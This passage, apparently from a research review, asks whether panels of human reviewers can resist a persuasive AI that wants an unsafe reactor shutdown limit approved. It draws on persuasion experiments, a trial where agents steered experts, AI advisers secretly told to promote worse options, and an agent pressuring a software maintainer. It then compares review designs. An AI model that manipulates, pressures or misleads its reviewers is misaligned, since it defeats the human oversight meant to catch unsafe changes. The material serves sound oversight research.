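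Language models have done less well at tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write the messages, and accurate targeting showed no advantage on average over its best untargeted message. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear gain. All of this evidence comes from a handful of political issues. In *Persuasive Political Targeting*, Druckman (2023) argues that research on whether targeting persuades people is surprisingly thin.

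### How an AI out-argued champion debaters

A persuader that sends everyone similar material can still be very effective. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how well AI systems and humans persuaded 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations across four experiments. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The experts could research their issues in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses.

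In the first three experiments, each conversation was about one of ten UK policies and typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Participants rated their attitudes from 0 to 100 before and afterwards, and a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to persuade by supplying information.

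Across the first two experiments, the AI moved people by 13.9 points relative to the control group. Debaters moved them 6.0 points less than the AI. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, study their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. Coached debaters still moved people 4.1 points less than the AI.

The researchers also slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters.

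| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Less than 1 | 0 |

When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference between humans and AI after adjusting for the number of claims. The 2025 experiments also found a link between claims and persuasion. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were hardly better than chance at telling when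 their partner had made things up.

The evidence on volume is good but not conclusive. The restriction changed speed and length together, so the slower AI may also have given people more time to think of objections. Still, in 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the others. The AI's lead over humans also held in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, which suggests that large amounts of information work on many kinds of people.

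The AI outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points on political attitudes, although the canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested a task the canvassers knew better, raising money for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus after the conversation. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised donations by 6.6% of the bonus and the AI by 21.3%. Most of that difference came from larger gifts. Deciding whether to give is closer to a reviewer's choice than deciding how much to give, and the AI increased the share of people who gave anything by only 6.0 percentage points more than the canvassers did (95% interval 2.6 to 9.5).

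These effects mostly wore off. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new donation decision. Fading would help a reviewer who hasn't decided yet, but not one who signed the same day, because the plant would already have raised the shutdown limit.

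### Does more information always help?

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) gives a reason for caution about the role of information. In two experiments with 19,145 people, seven models argued about the US minimum wage or cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. On tuition, the first four models increased the share of people who agreed with them by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The models had much more time than the video to make their case, so this comparison is weak evidence of which argued better.

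All the models were persuasive, and they ranked in much the same order on both issues, with Claude models first and Grok 4 usually last. Telling a model to rely on information didn't make it more persuasive overall. The instruction increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but reduced GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than the rest.

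This doesn't flatly contradict the study with the debaters, because Chen and colleagues changed the kind of case the models made, while the restriction on the AI changed how much it could write. Even without instructions to use information, the chatbots wrote several hundred words per conversation, which left plenty of room for arguments. The safest reading is that a persuader benefits from room to make many points, and that the same kind of point doesn't work equally well for every model.

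The second of these experiments also bears on whether people respond uniformly to persuasion. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Averaged over the four models, the effect was about 21 points when they argued for the policies and about 10 when they argued against them. This is another case in which both groups moved in the expected direction but one moved about twice as far. The two groups heard opposite arguments, though, so the gap could reflect the arguments as easily as the people.

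### Equal shifts from unequal starting points

So far, "uniform response" has meant that everyone is equally likely to accept the same argument. The experiments instead measured whether an argument shifts everyone's views by the same number of points. Equal shifts can produce very unequal acceptance because people start with different views.

Suppose reviewers approve a proposal only if they are at least 70% confident it is safe, and the persuader's argument raises anyone's confidence by 10 percentage points. A reviewer who starts at 62% ends at 72% and approves, while one who starts at 40% ends at 50% and refuses. The second reviewer stops the proposal even though the argument affected both equally.

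To see how much protection this gives, suppose each reviewer's starting confidence varies from case to case, independently of the other's, in a bell curve around 62 or 40 with a standard deviation of 10.

| Points added by the argument | Both approve if both start around 62 | Both approve if one starts around 62 and one around 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 78.3% | 14.0% |
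| 30 | 97.2% | 49.3% |

When the argument shifts both people by 10 points, the pair with different starting points is about 25 times as safe, even though tailoring would add nothing. So Coppock's evidence is less damaging to reviewer diversity than it first appears. In his tax experiment, Republican and Democratic professionals started about 2.5 points apart on the seven-point scale, several times as far as the article moved either group.

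The protection shrinks as the argument gets stronger, falling to a factor of two at 30 points. Based on the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive AI the researchers projected would move people who initially disagreed by 26.1 points, compared with 15.9 for people in general. This may well not carry over to reviewers, but if it did, someone who started at 40 would reach about 66, just short of the line. Sceptics may also move further than other people, which would narrow the gap that protects the plant.

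Two sceptics would be safer than one, but a reviewer who starts at 40 on every proposal will also refuse most of the sound ones. The plant needs reviewers who doubt flawed proposals without being strict about everything. The engineer might start around 40 on proposals with a chemistry flaw and around 62 on those with an operating flaw, while the operations manager does the opposite. A 10-point argument would then get either kind of flaw past the mixed pair 1.3% of the time. Two engineers would approve 16.8% of such proposals on average, nearly all of them with operating flaws.

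### One text with a reason for each reader

A persuader that can't send each reviewer a different argument could put several arguments in one long document. In the engineer-and-lawyer model, a document with both the simulation and the permit would succeed 36% of the time, the same as perfect tailoring, if each reader ignored the unfamiliar half. The persuader wouldn't need to know who was reading.

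If the unfamiliar half of the document put off a quarter of the people whom the familiar half would have persuaded, the document would succeed 0.36 × 0.75² = 20% of the time. A text with only one of the arguments succeeds 6% of the time, so the document would still do better unless the unfamiliar half put off more than 59% of those people.

Large numbers of claims could work in the same way. Suppose each claim has a 3% chance of persuading a particular reviewer, and that different claims persuade different reviewers. Twelve claims, about as many as the restricted AI made, would persuade a reviewer 31% of the time, and 37 claims would do so 68% of the time. The chance of persuading both of two reviewers would rise from 9% to 46%. The 3% is invented, but the example shows how a persuader that knows little about its readers could compensate by making more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues list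 this among three possible reasons why more claims go with more persuasion. The others are that each claim persuades everyone a little, and that people treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. They can't distinguish between the three with their data.

This leaves two explanations for why tailoring adds so little in experiments. People may respond alike, or they may differ, with a generic conversation already containing something for each of them. Using different kinds of reviewers gives little protection in either case, but the effect of a word limit depends on which is true. If people respond alike, it weakens the argument equally for everyone. But if a long text works by including something for every reader, the limit forces the persuader to choose whom to convince, and a mixed panel becomes useful again.

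Comparing tailored and generic arguments at 55 words per message would help to settle whether different arguments persuade different people. If so, tailoring should add much more in a short text than in a long conversation, which has more room to include something for everyone. The closest available evidence comes from experiments with single written messages, where tailoring by GPT-4 showed no clear advantage. That favours the view that voters respond alike, at least to political arguments.

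A long text works badly if a reason that wins over one reader repels another. Coppock separates information from group cues, which are messages about who supports a position. Learning that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually makes Republican voters like it more and Democratic voters like it less. Similarly, reading that a plant's production director is enthusiastic about the new limit might encourage the operations manager but make the engineer suspicious. A persuader writing for both could leave that out and rely on facts, which seldom move people's opinions in opposite directions.

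Factual claims carry a different risk when all the reviewers read the same text, because a claim meant to reassure one reviewer can be checked by another. A false statement that the cooling system has spare capacity could satisfy the manager, but the engineer can check it, find it false and start to doubt the rest of the document. To avoid this, the persuader would have to drop every false claim that any reviewer could disprove, which might leave little to tell the manager in support of an unsafe shutdown limit.

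## Do professional reviewers resist better than the public?

A false claim in a shared document is a risk for the persuader only if somebody checks it, and checking is a reviewer's job but not a survey participant's. Some evidence suggests that professionals are harder to persuade. In Coppock's flat-tax experiment, the newspaper article shifted policy professionals' views about half as much as the public's, although chance could just about explain the difference.

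Those professionals were still answering a survey. The engineer, lawyer and manager who review a change to the reactor differ from survey participants in at least six ways, some of which could make them easier to persuade.

| What a reviewer has | Likely effect on wrongful approval | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Lower, within the reviewer's own subject | An engineer can spot a bad assumption that a layperson would accept |
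| Access to evidence | Lower, unless the evidence comes from the AI | The engineer can rerun a simulation from raw plant data |
| Accountability | Probably lower | A reviewer who signs an unsafe change may lose their job |
| A reason for suspicion | Lower | A reviewer who knows that the AI wants approval can discount what it tells them |
| Repeated contact with the same system | Probably higher | The AI can learn what persuades the reviewer, who gets used to approving |
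| A right answer | Lower | The cooling system either keeps up with the reaction or doesn't, and a test can settle it |

Expertise can also make a reviewer easier to mislead, because only someone who understands a technical argument can find it convincing. In the two-reviewer model, the engineer accepted the technical argument six times as often as the lawyer did. Reviewing the same AI repeatedly can help, since a reviewer who catches it in a lie will probably read its next proposal more carefully. But if 99% of its proposals are sound, a reviewer can be right 99% of the time by approving everything unread, and few people stay alert under those conditions.

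### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, a summary of a randomised trial. The trial tested the common assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter when they hand part of their work to an AI agent. As reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics used to work out what causes what, to analyse a dataset with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

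The analysts were advising a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. They first had to make four choices about method, each between two options that a competent analyst could defend. They then had to assess whether the service made farms more productive and recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip. The agent had to make the best honest case for its option. It also had to change its position if the evidence contradicted it, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian press account.

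*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options. *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями*, a Ukrainian press account from OBOZ.UA, gives the share of analysts who chose the option their agent favoured.

| Choice | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | By production, or every farm equally | 90% |
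| How to compare farms | By their adjusted levels of productivity, or by how much productivity changed | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | All members, or only those enrolled in the service | 81% |

On average, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They therefore chose a given option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when it favoured the other, a gap of 72 percentage points. If nobody went against the agent out of contrariness, about 72% of these choices were decided by the coin flip that set which option the agent favoured.

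Some analysts had already taken a side before the agent made its case. They switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Having already formed a view therefore gives an expert some protection, but in this trial the agent overcame it more often than not.

*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect. But a trial this small could easily miss a real difference. If the more experienced half of the analysts had followed the agent 10 percentage points less often than the other half, the trial might not have detected it.

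### The weaker effect on the final recommendation

The agent also favoured one of the two final recommendations, but had less influence here. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of the analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. If the coin flips split the analysts about evenly, a rough 95% interval for this difference runs from −9 to 45 points. The researchers' main estimate was 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian press account, adds that the test was one-sided, so it could only detect an effect in the direction the agent favoured. This makes the evidence weaker than the same p-value from a two-sided test.

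By this stage the analysts had their own estimate of how much the service helped, and the cooperative's board had set a threshold of about 3% to 4%, so the analysts could compare the two without asking the agent. This fits the idea that people are harder to persuade when there is a right answer, or at least a clear standard.

But the agent had already influenced the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues predicted whether each analyst would recommend extending or ending the service, using only the options the agent had favoured in the four choices about method. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The plant's engineer might likewise refuse to be talked into approving an unsafe limit, yet rely on a heat balance whose assumptions the AI had suggested.

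The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But when they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. OBOZ.UA reports that the agent influenced the analysts who felt the recommendation was their own about as much as those who credited the agent. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI misses much of its influence.

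### How far the trial applies to a panel

The trial covered only one task, and neither option was wrong in any of the four choices about method. An analyst who followed a sensible argument for measuring yield per hectare made no mistake. The 86% is therefore not the probability that an expert accepts a wrong answer, which is presumably lower.

The researchers also strengthened the agent's leanings, so an ordinary coding assistant probably has less influence. This limitation matters less for a persuader, which would have a strong leaning of its own and no duty to be honest. Late registration is another weakness, because readers can be less sure that the researchers chose their tests before seeing the results. It is unlikely to explain an effect of 72 points, but it is a reason for caution about the smaller effects.

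Suppose two experts work separately with agents that favor the same one of two options. If each expert follows the agent 86% of the time and they decide independently, both will choose that option 74% of the time (0.86 × 0.86). With three experts, all of them will choose it 64% of the time. Two people choosing at random would both pick it 25% of the time.

Two experts who have never spoken agree 76% of the time because the agents share a leaning. Someone who didn't know about the leaning might take this agreement as confirmation. If the leaning is equally likely to go either way, the correlation between the experts' choices is about 0.52, far above the 0.2 in the first section's example. If the agents had opposite leanings, the experts would agree only 24% of the time.

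The trial didn't compare tailored with untailored advice, so it can't show how much a persuader would gain by adapting its case to each expert. Each analyst talked separately with an agent that could answer their objections, but every agent worked this way. There was also little room for improvement, since even perfect tailoring could only raise the agent's success rate from 86% to 100%, which would make it about 1.35 times as likely to succeed with both experts in a pair.

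Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or the analysts merely went along with it. If experts go along with whatever the AI recommends, they will respond alike to almost any argument, so neither tailoring the arguments nor choosing reviewers with different tastes in arguments will make much difference. Experts who weigh the arguments may be convinced by different ones. All 50 analysts had the same specialty, so the trial resembled a panel of three engineers more than a panel of an engineer, a lawyer and a manager.

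Keeping AI away from reviewers may make them slower and more prone to error. Another 11 analysts chose to do the task without the agent, and 6 of them made serious methodological errors, compared with 3 of the 50 who used it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. Mediafax notes that the groups aren't directly comparable, because the analysts who worked without AI had less experience on average. Still, an AI that influences a reviewer's judgement calls might also help that reviewer catch honest errors.

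### When one of the answers is wrong

A reviewer often has to make a series of judgement calls to estimate whether a reactor limit is safe. Suppose a limit is unsafe, but an engineer will find it acceptable if at least three of four calls, such as which summer's water temperatures to use, favour the AI's position. An engineer who chose at random would reach the wrong conclusion 31% of the time, and one who followed the AI on 86% of the calls would do so 90% of the time. Two engineers working separately would both be wrong 10% of the time if they chose at random and 82% of the time if they followed the AI at that rate. These figures assume that the calls are independent and that the trial's rate carries over, which it may not. They show how a persuader could win approval for something wrong without an expert having to accept an indefensible step.

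*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents analysed data on four scientific questions, including how immigration affects support for welfare. The researchers gave the agents opposing personas on each question, and each agent explored 100 versions of its analysis and reported one. Agents with opposing personas reached different conclusions from the same data, yet 137 of 160 runs passed a separate AI agent's review for major methodological errors. A human expert might have been a tougher reviewer, but checking for errors is still a weak defence when an AI can choose among many analyses that contain none. The engineer would do better to ask how the answer changes under other reasonable assumptions.

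In two studies, people received advice that was plainly bad. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. In it, 233 people considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones, and some AI advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option.

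The hidden instruction multiplied the odds that people would prefer the worse option by roughly five to eight. In the financial decisions, 86.8% of the people who talked to the simpler of the two misaligned advisers still called it helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. Also giving the AI established influence tactics did not reliably increase the effect. The advisers had participants' personality profiles, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of tailoring either.

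How much an increase in the odds matters depends on a person's starting error rate. Someone who would otherwise choose the worse option 10% of the time would choose it 36% to 47% of the time. A reviewer who would otherwise approve a bad proposal 2% of the time would approve it 9% to 14% of the time. If two such reviewers decided independently, both would approve about 0.9% to 2% of bad proposals instead of 0.04%. So professionals could resist much better than the public and still approve many more bad proposals than their ordinary error rate suggests. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment used hypothetical decisions and did not test clinicians treating patients or other professionals at work.

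The other study bears on accountability because it paid some people for right answers and penalised wrong ones. According to TecnoAndroid, Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro released the study in July 2026, and it covers five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. When they saw a deliberately wrong AI suggestion, they were much less willing to admit ignorance. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. The payments and penalties only slightly reduced the problem.

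This result is worrying for the plant, because a reviewer's "I don't know" should count as a refusal. Stronger incentives might work better, since a small payment is a poor substitute for the threat of losing a licence or being blamed for an explosion. But incentives can only make people try harder, and a lawyer who can't read a heat balance still won't be able to when the penalty for a mistake is higher.

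### What experts find when they have time

Experts can find serious problems in a carefully written argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. Part of the argument was that an AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause such harm.

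The reviewers looked for counterexamples and found two. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Both happened without stealth, through access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls, which an AI might also exploit.

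The review took each reviewer about a day a week for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work. The plant's engineer might have an hour. The reviewers were experts, but they didn't have a model of the system or the developer's supporting safety analyses. They were also reading a fixed document, with no AI to explain away the two accidents. The review shows that professionals can catch flaws in an argument, but not what share they catch, because nobody knows how many flaws there were.

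### Tailored deception at work

Spear phishing provides evidence on tailoring from a setting closer to the workplace. A scammer uses personal information, such as someone's job, hobbies or coworkers, to write a message meant to get them to click on a harmful link. The recipients have a reason to be suspicious, and clicking is clearly a mistake.

In research led by Derek Hansen, a cybersecurity professor at Brigham Young University, AI-written messages fooled people about 28% of the time and human-written ones 21% of the time, according to the Utah news outlet KSL. Participants correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written a message only 52% of the time. Job-related details were the most convincing, and messages that mentioned a coworker were 2.3 times as likely to get a click as messages from a generic organisation.

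This is far more than the 5% that tailoring added in the UK political experiments. The comparison is loose, because a coworker's name makes the message seem to come from someone the recipient already trusts rather than giving them a better argument for clicking. They therefore don't stop to check. An AI at the plant could do something similar by telling the lawyer that the engineer was happy with the cooling calculations. If this raised each of three independent reviewers' chance of wrongly approving from 5% to 11.5%, all three would do so about 12 times as often, though still only 0.15% of the time.

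Phishing figures can make a panel look weaker than it is, because a scammer may need only one employee to click. If each of three people has a 28% chance of falling for a message, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, but only a 2.2% chance that all three will. A persuader has a harder task when the panel must be unanimous, because every member has to be convinced. Reviewers also have longer to think than someone clearing an inbox, and they can call the engineer with questions.

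### Outside the laboratory

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results but doubts that AI persuasion will make as much difference as some people claim. Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, but outside the laboratory the persuader first has to get someone's attention. Simon considers that harder than persuading them, and changing a view that someone already holds is harder still.

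He cites an estimate that AI campaigns spend $48 to $75 for each voter they persuade, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. AI's large advantage in conversation therefore shrinks to a saving of roughly a quarter to a half.

Simon's argument is about the public and is much weaker for reviewers. The plant pays them to read the AI's proposals, so the AI has their attention from the start. As for existing views, the analysts who had taken a side before hearing from the agent still switched 60% of the time when it disagreed. But those questions had two defensible answers, and a reviewer who has just measured the cooling flow may be much harder to persuade.

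Other parts of a real workplace help the reviewer resist. Participants in most persuasion experiments hear from one source and then give their answer. The plant's manager also hears from the night shift, the engineer can check instruments, and either of them can put off the decision. An experiment that leaves these out may overstate how easily a professional gives in.

Professional reviewers sometimes resist pressure from an AI. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, reported that an AI agent had pressured the maintainer of an open-source software project, who refused its code. Like the plant's engineer, a maintainer has the expertise to judge a change and the power to reject it. But one refusal doesn't show how often maintainers refuse. Failed pressure is also easier to notice than successful persuasion, because a reviewer who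 has been persuaded may sincerely describe the approval as their own decision, as many of the analysts did.

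## Which review arrangements keep differences between reviewers useful?

Reviewers often can't tell when an AI has persuaded them, so an organisation can't rely on them to report it. But it can decide what each reviewer sees, who the reviewers are and when they talk to one another. The evidence on these arrangements comes mainly from economic theory, academic peer review, auditing and experiments on group judgement. None of it comes from panels that faced an AI arguing for its own proposal.

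### One written case for everyone

The simplest arrangement is to give every reviewer the same written case and rule out private conversations with the AI. The AI then can't choose a different argument for each reviewer, or quietly change its argument when one objects. In the engineer-and-lawyer example, with acceptance rates of 0.6 and 0.1, this lowers the chance that both wrongly approve from 36% back to 6%.

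Similarly, Haghtalab and colleagues point out that US courts strictly prohibit prosecutors from speaking privately with jurors, and that a prosecutor who could speak privately with each one would be more persuasive.

The plant should also limit the length of the text, since a long document could include a different argument to persuade each reviewer. Even a short text that all the reviewers share helps little if they respond to it in the same way.

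The main drawback is that reviewers can't ask quick questions. An engineer who doesn't understand one setting in a simulation has to guess or refuse. The plant could allow written questions and send every answer to the whole panel, which is slower but lets each reviewer check what the AI told the others.

### Reviewers the source can't choose or recognise

Hiding the reviewers' identities from an AI prevents it from preparing by studying their old emails and past decisions. This is a weaker defence than giving all the reviewers the same text, though, because even separate arguments picked at random persuade the engineer and the lawyer about twice as often as one text for both.

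Academic conferences have tried random assignment for a different purpose, to stop some reviewers from getting a friend's paper by lying about their interests. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that lets organisers cap the probability that any reviewer gets any particular paper, then finds the best random assignment within those caps. On data reconstructed from a 2018 machine-learning conference, a 50% cap kept 90.8% of the best possible match between reviewers and papers. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) used real reviews from a workshop and from a conference with 8,450 papers, and estimated that randomness reduced review quality only marginally.

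A field experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat is closer to the reactor example. Plants with high pollution potential had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) instead gave half of 473 plants a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

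Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. But the four changes were introduced together, so nobody can tell how much random assignment contributed. The auditors also had a financial reason to misreport, which is a different problem from being persuaded.

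Random assignment can undo reviewer diversity. Suppose the plant draws two reviewers at random from a large pool that is half engineers and half lawyers, and everyone reads the same text. Each reviewer accepts it with an average probability of 35%, so both accept 12.25% of the time, compared with 6% when the panel always has one of each. The plant should draw one reviewer at random from the engineers and one from the lawyers. The algorithm from Jecmen and colleagues can already enforce a similar rule, in which organisers group reviewers, for example by university, and keep two members of the same group off the same paper.

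A plant with only one lawyer has no pool of lawyers to draw from. It could borrow reviewers from other sites, but they may not know how slowly this plant's night shift responds.

### What reviewers gain by comparing notes

If the AI does talk to reviewers separately, they can share what it told them. Economists have studied how such sharing affects a persuader who sends private messages to rational receivers.

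Haghtalab and colleagues give the example of a seller whose product may be good or bad, and three buyers: one trusting, one cautious and one extremely sceptical. The seller's best private scheme is to recommend a good product to all three, and a bad one to the trusting buyer alone 50% of the time, to the trusting and cautious buyers 49.9% of the time, and to all three 0.1% of the time. If the sceptic mentions getting no recommendation, the other two know the product is bad, because the seller recommends a good one to everybody. If each sale brings in 1, the seller's expected profit from a bad product then falls from about 0.9 to 0.002.

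A seller who plans for one leaked message can keep a profit of about 0.22. Each further leak halves the share of profit that the seller's method guarantees. In some cases, the number of leaks needed to make private messages no better than public ones grows only logarithmically with the number of receivers, so a few honest conversations can be enough even in a large group.

It matters a lot which buyer talks to the others. The trusting buyer always gets a recommendation, so the others learn nothing from hearing about it. If the seller expects one randomly chosen buyer to tell the others about their recommendation, it can keep about two thirds of its profit. At the plant, the reviewer who is hardest to satisfy would probably give the most useful account.

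Sharing among only some of the reviewers may not help. Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi (2025), in *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication*, consider a company that needs five of nine clients to adopt its software. The clients initially think the software has a one-in-three chance of being good, and they adopt it if they come to think the chance is at least one half. If the clients don't communicate, the company can recommend the software to all of them when it is good and, when it is bad, still recommend it 90% of the time to five clients chosen at random. A client who gets a recommendation then thinks the software has exactly an even chance of being good, and adopts it.

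| Who shares messages | Number of links | Company reaches five clients |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 93.3% |
| Four separate pairs | 4 | 88.9% |
| Each client with two neighbours, in a circle | 9 | 93.3% |
| Everyone with everyone | 36 | 66.7% |

The circle has more than twice as many links as the pairs but gives the clients no protection, because the company knows who talks to whom and can plan its messages around this. Only complete sharing reduces the company's success to what it could achieve with public messages.

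This reversal depends on the company needing only five clients. If it needed all nine, the pattern of sharing would make no difference. Each client can be misled about bad software at most half the time, so all nine can be misled together at most half the time, and a public message already achieves that. The company would succeed 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 66.7% of the time.

Word of mouth does not always help the persuader. In the model in *Persuasion in Networks* (Zhang, 2024), people pass on a message only if it has persuaded them. The sender wants to reach sceptics while keeping possible bad news from people who already believe in the product. If both groups are equally well connected, a sender who cares only about the average number of people persuaded can do no better than a public announcement. Using the network helps that sender only if the sceptics are sufficiently better connected. The model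 has infinitely many people, so it is a poor guide to a panel of three reviewers.

The plant's reviewers are unlikely to calculate like these buyers and clients, but they can notice contradictions. Suppose the AI would win over both the engineer and the lawyer 36% of the time, and comparing notes exposes it with probability c, so that it succeeds with probability 0.36 × (1 − c). Comparing notes would have to expose the AI 83% of the time to work as well as giving both reviewers the same text. That would be difficult, because the lawyer can't tell whether two accounts of a heat balance agree.

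### What discussion does to their judgement

Talking also makes people more alike, which could destroy the differences that the plant chose them for. In the best-known study of this, *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, five times each. Between rounds, the students saw their group's average estimate, everyone's estimates or nothing, depending on the question. They earned money only for accuracy, so they had no reason to agree for its own sake. Seeing other people's estimates brought their own much closer together without significantly reducing the group's error. It also made the students more confident.

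Later researchers dispute how harmful this is. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that seeing others' estimates reliably improved group judgement when everyone had equal influence. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people, including those from both of these papers. They concluded that no pattern of influence is best for every task. For example, if most estimates are low and a few are far too high, a group may do better when one member has extra influence, because the wild guesses then affect the result less.

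Mixed panels may be especially likely to converge. *Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds* reports that groups herded more after discussion when their members had started with more varied opinions. In *Adolescents show collective intelligence which can be driven by a geometric mean*, estimates within a group were strongly correlated after discussion but not before. Only 76 of the 147 participants improved on their initial individual estimates after the discussion.

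Most of this debate is about averages, but a veto depends on each reviewer's own estimate. Suppose the AI proposes a shutdown limit of 195°C when the highest safe limit is 190°C. The engineer thinks the highest safe limit is 180°C, and the manager thinks it is 220°C. Their average is 200°C, which is 10 degrees too high, but the engineer vetoes the proposal. If they talk and both settle on 200°C, the average stays the same and the manager's estimate becomes much more accurate, but both now approve an unsafe limit.

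Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) tested yes-or-no judgements in *The Crowd Classification Problem*. In 60 trials, 20 people answered a factual question, saw how the others had answered and answered again. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points in groups where the majority was right at first, and fell by 6.3 points in groups where it was wrong. People in a minority are the most likely to switch, so the majority tends to grow whether or not it is right. The paper recommends keeping people independent if they must decide by voting.

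Under the plant's rule, one refusal is enough to stop an unsafe change, but if the only person refusing gives in, the change is approved. If each of three reviewers independently has a 0.6 probability of wrongly accepting an unsafe change, all three accept it 21.6% of the time, and exactly one refuses 43.2% of the time. In the 2021 experiment, 13% of the people who were right at first changed their answer after seeing the others'. If lone refusers gave in at that rate, unsafe approvals would rise to 27.2%. Lone refusers could well give in more often, since they face more disagreement than most of those people did.

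Discussion can make the panel safer only when all three reviewers have approved a proposal, because a single refusal already stops it. The plant could collect the votes first and treat any refusal as final for that version of the proposal. Only after a unanimous approval would the reviewers compare what the AI had told them, and any of them could then withdraw their approval. This would let them compare notes without putting pressure on a lone refuser. The drawback is that a reviewer who misreads a sound proposal won't hear a colleague's correction before the refusal becomes final, and the AI then has to submit a revised version to everyone. Each resubmission also gives the AI another chance to persuade the reviewers, so the plant would need to limit how many it allows.

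### A reviewer who never hears the argument

In all the arrangements so far, every reviewer sees the AI's argument. The plant could instead have at least one reviewer who sees the evidence but never the argument. Suppose the engineer hears the AI's best argument for a bad proposal and accepts it with probability 0.6, while a second reviewer works only from plant data and wrongly approves 5% of bad proposals. Both approve a bad proposal 0.6 × 0.05 = 3% of the time, compared with 6% when the AI must give both reviewers the same text and 36% when it can write a separate text for each.

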